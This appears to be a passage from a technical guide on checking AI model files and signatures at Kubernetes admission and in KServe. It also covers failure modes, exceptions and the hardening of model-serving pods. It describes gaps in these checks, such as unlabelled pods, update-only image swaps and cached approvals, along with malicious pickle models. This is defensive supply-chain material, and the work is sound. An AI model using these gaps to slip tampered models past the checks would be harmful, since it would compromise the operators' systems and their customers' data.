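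The timing of a check also matters, because KServe adds the model to the pod rather than the Deployment. A policy that examines only Deployments would allow a template with no model in it. A mutating controller that checks the pod before KServe's controller runs would also miss the model. A validating controller runs after all mutating controllers, so it receives the final pod.

Kyverno's *verify images* describes checks in both stages. In the mutating stage, Kyverno verifies an image and replaces its tag with a digest. In the validating stage, it then refuses any matching image that has no digest or no record of a successful check. The Sigstore controller also converts tags to digests, so the cluster runs the same image that the controller admitted.

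Kyverno caches successful checks for 60 minutes by default to avoid repeated calls to the registry, so it may keep accepting an image for up to an hour after the publisher withdraws the signature. In an emergency, the team can make Kyverno check again by changing the policy.

Both tools check a signature on the OCI image, not the `model.sig` file that a publisher may have placed beside the weights. Whoever packages the model therefore has to verify the original files and then sign the image. An automated build job can do both, and the admission policy then checks for that job's identity.

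### Sigstore's model validation operator

A team that doesn't want to package its models can run a verification program inside the pod. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces the model validation operator, which adds such a program automatically. An operator is software that extends Kubernetes with new kinds of object, in this case one called ModelValidation.

The team creates a ModelValidation object with the path of the model, the path of its signature and the signer's expected identity. It then adds the label `validation.rhtas.redhat.com/ml: "true"` to the pods that use the model. When the API server receives a request for a pod with this label, the operator's webhook adds an init container that runs the model-signing tool. The model server starts only if verification succeeds.

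The admission controller here only makes sure that a verifier will check the model later, when the files are available. The method therefore works with models of any size and needs no change to the server.

The operator acts only on pods that have the label when they are created. A pod without the label starts without a check, whether somebody forgot it or left it out on purpose, so a second admission rule has to require the label.

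Each namespace (a named section of a cluster, often used by one team) can have only one ModelValidation object, so two models with different signers would need two namespaces. Anyone with permission to edit the object can change the expected signer, so ordinary developers shouldn't have that permission.

The operator verifies only files on a mounted volume, such as a persistent disk or an object store that appears as a folder. It doesn't support KServe's `s3://` or `hf://` addresses. Kubernetes runs init containers one after another, so if the verifier ran before KServe's storage initializer, the model folder would still be empty. The operator is therefore a better fit for a team that stores its model on a shared disk than for the team in the running example.

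Kliukovkin notes that the operator also has no option to accept only one exact digest, so any model from the expected signer passes. Sigstore introduced the operator as alpha software, and Red Hat has since included it in a product, Trusted Artifact Signer. Sigstore's plans include verification at admission for packaged models, better separation between teams and a link to the policy controller.

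### A check inside the storage initializer

Kliukovkin proposes putting the check in KServe's storage initializer, the one part of the platform that handles every downloaded byte. The team would add a verification block to its InferenceService with the expected digest, the expected signer or both. The initializer would check the files before the server could open them, and could hash them as they arrive, adding almost no time.

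KServe can already decrypt protected models in its storage initializer, inside hardware that hides the data from the machine's operator. Decryption controls who can read the model, and the proposal would add a check that it is the right model.

The design leaves out modelcars and image volumes because admission tools can check those, and a second check would make it unclear which one is responsible. It also postpones support for `oci+fetch://`, although that path has no other protection. The developers still have to decide how to treat Hugging Face branch names and whether an encrypted model's signature should cover the encrypted or the decrypted files.

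The proposal was under review in July 2026, and there is no public sign that KServe has merged it since. A team should check its KServe version's documentation for the feature before relying on it.

The team can build a similar check today. Since version 0.11, according to KServe (2023), a cluster can use a custom storage container for chosen address prefixes, for example to connect to a private model registry. The team could write a container that downloads the model, compares it with the manifest and exits with an error if anything differs. Putting the manifest's digest in the address, as in `checked://chat-7b/e60b2d91`, would make the expected value part of the deployment specification.

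An admission controller can verify this custom container by digest, because the pod lists its image like any other. The container then verifies the model. But the team has to maintain the program, and the check doesn't apply to pods created without KServe.

### Refusing, warning and failing

Most of these tools can either refuse a workload or let it run and report the problem. Reporting is useful at first, because an existing cluster usually contains workloads that nobody has signed. The settings have different names, and each tool has further ways to let a workload through:

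| Tool | Refuses | Only reports | Other ways past the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyverno | `Deny` | `Audit` | A policy exception |
| Sigstore policy controller | `enforce` (default) | `warn` | A namespace without the opt-in label |
| Model validation operator | Always | No such mode | A pod without the label |
| Proposed KServe check | `enforce` | `warn` | An exemption for the namespace |

Under Kliukovkin's proposal, warn mode would start the pod even if the model failed its check, and would record the failure in the InferenceService's status, an event and a metric. Kliukovkin says this gives no protection and should last only for a limited migration period. An attacker's model would serve customers until somebody read the warning. Only cluster administrators could set the mode for a namespace, so that a careless team could not exempt itself.

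A verifier can also fail to reach a result because the signature is missing, the server with the trusted keys is unreachable, or the verifier crashes. A check that then refuses the workload fails closed, and one that accepts it fails open. Kliukovkin's enforce mode fails closed on every error. This is necessary because an attacker who controls the storage could otherwise alter a signed model and pass the check by deleting `model.sig`.

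Kubernetes has a separate setting for webhooks called `failurePolicy`. With `Fail`, the API server rejects the request if the webhook doesn't respond in time, and with `Ignore` it continues without the check. This setting is easy to confuse with the choice between refusing and reporting. One example in Kyverno's documentation combines `failurePolicy: Fail` with `Audit`. A cluster configured this way would reject pods when Kyverno is down but accept unsigned images when Kyverno is working.

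Software bugs can make a check fail open whatever its settings. The release notes for Kyverno 1.18.0 list a fix for a bug that silently skipped image verification when a change to a resource failed. Regularly submitting a pod that the cluster should refuse would reveal such a bug, which would not appear on a dashboard that shows only successful checks.

Failing closed also makes it easy for an attacker to stop the service. Anyone who can write to the object store can change one byte of the model, and no new pod will start. Kliukovkin accepts this risk, reasoning that an outage is better than serving an unknown model. That is right for most services, because an attacker with write access could cause an outage anyway by deleting the files.

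Pods that are already running continue, so the damage may stay hidden until traffic rises or a machine fails. A service that shuts down all its pods when idle would fail at the next request. The team can limit the outage by keeping a second copy of the model under a different account and regularly testing that a new pod can start. An image volume also helps, because machines that already hold the image don't need the registry.

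Signature checks that depend on outside services add another cause of outages. Kliukovkin recommends that clusters without internet access verify with fixed keys or certificates and their own trust settings. Comparing digests needs no outside service.

### Changes after the check

The storage initializer, the operator and a custom container all leave a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, an interval between checking a file and using it. Somebody could change the files on disk during that interval, and restarting only the server's container doesn't repeat the check.

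The gap matters most just before the server reads the weights. Once they are in memory, a change on disk has no effect until the next restart. The team can therefore repeat the manifest check in the server container's own start command, which runs after every restart. This adds a second pass over 14 GB each time but reduces the gap from the lifetime of the pod to the seconds between the second check and loading. Kliukovkin mentions a prototype in which the operator keeps a verifier running beside the server. It would detect later changes but could report them only after they happened.

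Image volumes have a smaller gap because Kubernetes always mounts them read-only, so an intruder would need control of the machine to change the files. But the stored copy can stay on a machine for months, and the runtime compares digests when it downloads an image, not each time it starts a pod from that copy. If an intruder altered the stored model, later pods on that machine would load it under the correct digest. Removing the altered copy requires replacing the machine, not just restarting the pod.

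The pod can also change after admission. A user with the right permission can replace a container's image in a running pod, which the API server treats as an update, not a new pod. Some policies in Kyverno's documentation apply only to `CREATE` requests, while others cover both `CREATE` and `UPDATE`. With a `CREATE`-only policy, somebody could start a pod from a signed image and then switch it to an unsigned one. The team should cover both operations, particularly if it uses modelcars. Kubernetes doesn't allow changes to the list of volumes in an existing pod, so an image volume keeps the reference that the admission controllers accepted.

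## Turning the evidence into an admission rule

An admission controller has at most 30 seconds to respond, but a careful reading of a model's custom code can take days, so most organisations need to decide twice. At intake, when a model enters the internal registry, the team has time to run scans, convert files and read code. At deployment, the cluster only has to confirm that the team approved the model's digest for the service being deployed and hasn't withdrawn the approval.

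### From intake to deployment

Official guidance concentrates on intake. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), a joint document with CISA and five other agencies, advises organisations to inspect a new model in a secure development zone before running it in their main environment. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and seven partner agencies recommend a registry of specific model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Supply Chain Best Practices* supports a second check at deployment, calling for signed metadata that a company can validate when it takes in software and again when it deploys it.

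If the team checked models only at intake, it would miss files changed later in the object store and models never submitted for intake. Checking only at deployment would leave no time for conversion or human review.

Something has to carry the intake decision to the cluster. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate that allows, quarantines or blocks a model and always writes a machine-readable record of its reasons. Theirs is a position paper without test results, but the record is easy to adopt. For the team's 14 GB model, it could look like this:

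```yaml
model: chat-7b
manifest_digest: e60b2d91
service: support-chat
format: safetensors
remote_code: false
minimum_loader:
  transformers: 5.3.0
outbound_network: none
approved_by: model-review@example.org
review_again_by: 2027-06-05
```

The intake job signs the record, and the cluster accepts records only from that job's identity. A signed record stays valid after the team withdraws its approval, so the cluster also needs a current list of approved digests that only the reviewers can edit. If the team packages the model as an image, an admission policy can look up the image's digest in that list. For an `s3://` address, the custom storage container has to check the files against the approved digests after downloading them.

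### Seven tests in order

The procedure below uses the same seven tests for both decisions, but a failure often has different consequences.

| Test | Failure at intake | Failure at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The request gives a fixed digest, and the files match it | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2. An accepted signer vouched for every file | Refuse a bad signature, review a missing or unfamiliar one | Refuse if the team's own signature is missing |
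| 3. Every file the loader might open has an allowed format | Review, then convert or refuse | Refuse |
| 4. Somebody has reviewed all code and the chat template | Review | Refuse |
| 5. The loader has the current security fixes | Warn, and record the minimum version | Refuse if the flaw can run code, otherwise warn |
| 6. The scan finished and found nothing | Review | Refuse if a later scan led to a confirmed finding |
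| 7. An inventory lists the model, the image and the libraries | Warn, and generate one | Refuse new services, warn existing ones |

The digest comes first because every later result applies only to particular bytes. The signature check comes before any program parses the model, so a file with a forged signature never reaches a parser it might exploit. The format test comes before the scan because a clean result is weak evidence of safety when the scanner can't read the format.

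The procedure ends if the model is refused, but continues if a test calls for a review, because the remaining automatic tests can run while a person reads the code, and the reviewer should see all the results together. A clean scan can't cancel an earlier failure, and a scan that raises an alarm leads only to a review, because most alarms are false.

The signature has to cover every file. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that signing the whole release and verifying it at the time of use would prevent their attack through templates, but say publishers on open hubs rarely do this. Most public models are unsigned, so refusing every unsigned model at intake would leave the team with very few to choose from. But once the team has approved and signed its own copy, the server should not start if the signature is missing at deployment, even if the cause is innocent.

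For the format test, the Australian Cyber Security Centre says that safe formats and safe loading settings rarely have significant downsides. That is true for most language models but too optimistic for libraries such as flair, whose models don't load with PyTorch's restricted loader.

The loader needs its own test because a model file can stay the same while the software around it changes. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a Python library that records a model's digest and software environment, then checks both before loading. Verification took 3.3 seconds for a 1 GiB file, which suggests about 43 seconds for the team's model. But the comparison also flags a mismatch when somebody installs a security fix. The team should therefore require a minimum loader version, as in the record above, and use a tool like Modelstamp to detect unexpected changes.

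The inventory comes last because a missing one is weak evidence of whether the model is dangerous. The team needs it later, when it has to find every copy of the model. A warning with an end date is reasonable for old services that never had an inventory. Google Cloud reports that Google first ran its own deployment check in a monitoring mode, which revealed existing problems without stopping production. The operations team then spent more time fixing problems than preventing them, and new projects at Google now typically start with enforcement.

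### Three candidates for the support service

Suppose the team is considering three models for `support-chat`. The first needs no custom code, and its publisher has signed its safetensors files. The second is popular but available only as a pickle file, which the restricted loader refuses. The third is a quantised GGUF file from a publisher the team doesn't know.

| Test | Signed safetensors | Popular pickle file | Quantised GGUF |
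|---|---|---|---|
| Digest | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Signer | Pass | No signature, review | Unknown signer, review |
| Format | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Code and template | Pass after a short review | Pass after a short review | Template differs from the original, review |
| Loader | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Scan | Pass | Alarm for `getattr`, review | Pass, but no evidence about the weights |
| Inventory | Pass | Pass | Original model named but unconfirmed |
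| **Decision** | **Approve** | **Refuse this file, convert it and resubmit** | **Refuse for production** |

The team approves the safetensors model. The team obtained the publisher's expected identity from outside the repository, and the signed list includes the configuration and the chat template. A reviewer confirms that `config.json` has no `auto_map` entry and reads the template. The team then signs its copy. The approval covers the risk of code running at load time. Separate tests are needed to check whether the model answers customers well or has a backdoor in its weights.

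The pickle file fails the format test, however popular it is. The restricted loader stops at `getattr`, and the team shouldn't approve that function or disable the loader just to get the model running.

Tan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an unsigned model from a public hub uses a format that can run code. Their gate quarantines the model, records what is missing, and requests either a copy in an allowed format or evidence of its origin. A company may also load the file in a sandbox, and the gate blocks the file if it starts unexpected processes or tries to contact an outside server. A test that shows no suspicious behavior shouldn't lead to approval, because malicious code may stay inactive during the test.

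The team instead converts the pickle file on an isolated machine. The resulting safetensors file is a new artifact with a new digest, so it starts again at the first test. The team's signature on it shows only that the team did the conversion. If the model depends on Python objects that safetensors can't store, the team has to choose another model or request an exception.

The GGUF file is harder to judge because it could pass every automatic test. Its format can't call code, a script finds no extra bytes after the last tensor, and a reviewer could replace the altered template. But its publisher hasn't disclosed enough for anyone to rebuild it and confirm that its weights came from the model named on its card. *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, a talk by two Red Hat engineers (Ayushi and Sharma, 2026), lists quantised models among the cases where verification still breaks, along with models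 merged with an adapter (a small set of extra weights from fine-tuning).

The team loses little by refusing the GGUF file, because it can verify the full-precision weights and quantise them itself. It might accept the file for a one-day experiment on a machine with no secrets. Brandes (2026), in *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, argues that the required evidence should grow with the authority an artifact receives. He scores that authority from 0 to 3 and requires scores at least as high for the artifact's identity, its route into the company, and the company's ability to withdraw it.

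On Brandes's scale, a model that can affect a production service scores 3 for authority, but a pinned digest scores only 2 for identity. The team could close that gap by verifying a signature or limiting what the model can reach. In a sandbox, where authority scores 1, the pinned digest is more than enough. The scores are less exact than they look, because nothing shows that a 2 for identity balances a 2 for authority. But the underlying question, what the file could reach if it were hostile, is still the right one to ask before deciding how much review it needs.

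### Exceptions and emergency overrides

Some useful models will fail a test, and a rule without exceptions invites people to switch it off. NSA accepts that parts of a supply chain may not meet an organisation's standards, and asks that somebody understand and accept the risk in those cases. An exception should record:

- the digest it covers, because an exception for a model's name would also cover the next version;
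- the test that failed, and why no other model will do;
- an owner, who has the authority to shut the service down;
- an expiry date, for example after 90 days;
- any extra limits on the server.

An expired exception blocks new pods but doesn't stop those already running, so a service may seem healthy until it restarts and fails. The team should warn the owner a few weeks before the exception expires and list the pods that still depend on it. The team should also count exceptions by test. If half of all requests concern the same harmless NumPy type, the team should review that type once and change the rule.

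An emergency override is an exception that can't wait for the usual review, for example because the signing service is down and customers have no working model. Before using one, the team has to know whether a check failed or didn't finish. *Kube-Policies BinauthZ*, from the payments company Block, makes this distinction in the company's checks on container images. It treats an invalid signature as a permanent failure and a network timeout as a temporary one that the cluster may retry. If the check doesn't finish within ten seconds, the cluster refuses the workload.

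If the signature check can't finish, an override is defensible for a digest on the approved list, because comparing digests needs no outside service. An override is much harder to defend for files that don't match their digest, since an attacker may have changed them and caused the emergency. NSA recommends that two people control access to model weights, and the same safeguard suits an override. The override should cover one digest in one namespace, expire within a day and lead to a review. Switching off the admission controller would be quicker, but it would also let every other unchecked workload into the cluster.

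### Withdrawing an approval

An approved model may turn out to contain a trojan, or its publisher may report a stolen signing key. The team then has to do more than delete a line from a list:

1. Remove the digest from the approved list and add it to a list of refused digests, so that nobody can submit the same files again.
2. Clear stored results, since Block, like Kyverno by default, keeps them for an hour.
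3. Find the running pods through the inventory and replace them.
4. Delete the model from the object store and from machines that keep a copy, and save one isolated copy for investigators.
5. If the model could run code, replace every password and key that its pods could read.

The open-source project *ai-model-registry* builds part of this into the registry. Each artifact is in one of five states: acquired, quarantined, trusted, revoked or deleted. Servers can load only trusted artifacts. Keeping "revoked" separate from "deleted" is sensible, because a registry that kept no record of a bad model could accept it again.

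NSA advises organisations to prepare for automatic rollback to the last known good version. It also recommends archiving a copy of each release and storing the digests separately in a secure place. The older version should go through the deployment check like any other, or the team might restore a model it had withdrawn.

When a loading library has a flaw, the model's digest can stay approved. The team instead raises the library's minimum version in the record, and the cluster then rejects any server image with an older version.

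### Limits on the running server

A model could pass all seven tests and still run hostile code, for instance through an undiscovered parser flaw. The damage would then depend on the server's permissions. The NSA recommends hardened containers or virtual machines, and firewalls that allow only listed connections. Tan and colleagues' gate requires similar limits before a model can enter production.

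In Kubernetes, the following settings cover much of this for `support-chat`:

```yaml
# In the pod's specification
automountServiceAccountToken: false
containers:
- name: model-server
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
    readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
    allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
---
# A separate rule that blocks outbound connections
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
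metadata:
  name: support-chat-no-outbound
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: support-chat
  policyTypes: ["Egress"]
```

The first setting keeps the Kubernetes service-account token out of the pod. The security settings stop the server from running as the administrator and from changing its own program files. The network rule blocks all outbound connections, but the server can still reply to requests.

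With these limits, the credential stealer JFrog found in November would have had no service-account token to steal and no way to upload anything. The network rule would also stop a reverse shell. The container's environment should also hold no passwords that the server doesn't need.

The network rule applies to the whole pod, including the storage initializer. With an `s3://` address, the team has to permit connections to the object store, and hostile code in the server could then reach the store too. The team should therefore give the pod a credential that can only read this one model. With an image volume instead, the pod needs no outbound access. The rule has no effect if the cluster's network software doesn't support such rules, so the team should test it by trying to open a connection from inside the pod.

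Read-only files cause some inconvenience because many servers write temporary files or compiled routines to disk. These servers need a small writable folder that is deleted with the pod.

Hostile code could still read customers' questions and change the answers, because the server needs access to both. It could also hide stolen text in the answers. Monitoring may help. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) suggests recording which library functions a model uses during testing and raising an alarm if it later uses others, such as functions that open files or network connections.

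### How often organisations apply such rules

Google has enforced a rule of this type on its own software for years. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a check on every service that runs on Borg, the company's internal cluster system. The check requires review and approval before deployment, mainly to stop a rogue employee from running unreviewed code. In a separate paper, Google recommends that other organisations adapt the same approach to AI models instead of inventing a new one. Block, a smaller company, has built a similar check, though it covers container images, not models.

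Evidence from ordinary companies comes mainly from a survey that JFrog (2026) commissioned. In January and February 2026, 1,508 IT professionals in eight countries answered questions about their employers, all with at least 1,000 staff. Of these organisations, 55% used an automated list of approved models, 41% maintained a list manually, and 3% let anyone use any model.

Those figures probably make the controls look stronger than they are. JFrog itself points out that a list nobody scans for malicious content is only "a list of names". JFrog also sells products that manage such lists, so it benefits if companies conclude they need better ones. Other answers suggest gaps. For open-source packages and other outside components, 58% of respondents enforced controls at a central registry and 57% in production, but these are separate totals, so the share that did both could be much lower. Ayushi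 and Sharma judge that companies almost never sign and verify AI models.

There appears to be no public measurement of how often teams bypass a model rule, but individual cases are easy to find, such as flair's disabled restricted loader and the patched libraries that Siddiq and colleagues came across. In both cases, people bypassed a control because it blocked a model they considered legitimate.

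### Do strict rules drive people around them?

Security rules can reduce security if they push people towards unmonitored routes. An engineer who has to wait two weeks for approval may download the model to a laptop, or copy its weights into a container image, which a rule for models doesn't cover. The company then has the same model with no digest, review or inventory entry.

The JFrog survey gives this objection some support. Half of the respondents said developers wait a week or longer for approval of a new open-source package, and 23% said two weeks or longer. Handling security exemptions was among the most time-consuming tasks for 38%. JFrog argues that long waits give developers a reason to avoid the process, but the survey doesn't show how developers responded to the waits.

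The best reply is to make the approved route faster. The signed safetensors model in the example needs only a few minutes of a reviewer's attention, and the team could approve popular models before anyone asks for them. Waits can fall. The share of respondents who reported waiting a week or longer was higher a year earlier, at 68%. JFrog attributes the improvement to automation, although two surveys can't establish the cause. A short delay is also useful because it gives others time to discover a malicious upload.

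Engineers also need somewhere to try unapproved models. An isolated machine without company credentials lets them test a new release on the day it appears and submit it for review only if it proves useful.

A company can also block unmanaged downloads. Hugging Face's *Network Security* describes a paid feature that blocks chosen repositories for people on the company's network, with a list of exceptions. One option blocks the files but leaves the model cards readable, so an engineer can still find and request a model. The block doesn't cover a laptop on a home connection or downloads from other hubs.

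The deployment decision limits what an engineer gains by going around intake, because the cluster refuses any digest that isn't on the approved list. The team can cover weights inside container images by having its build system reject images that contain unapproved model files. Neither check protects the engineer's laptop, where a malicious pickle file would run with the engineer's passwords and access keys. The objection is strongest for experiments on personal machines, so a team that introduces strict rules for production should provide the isolated test machine at the same time.
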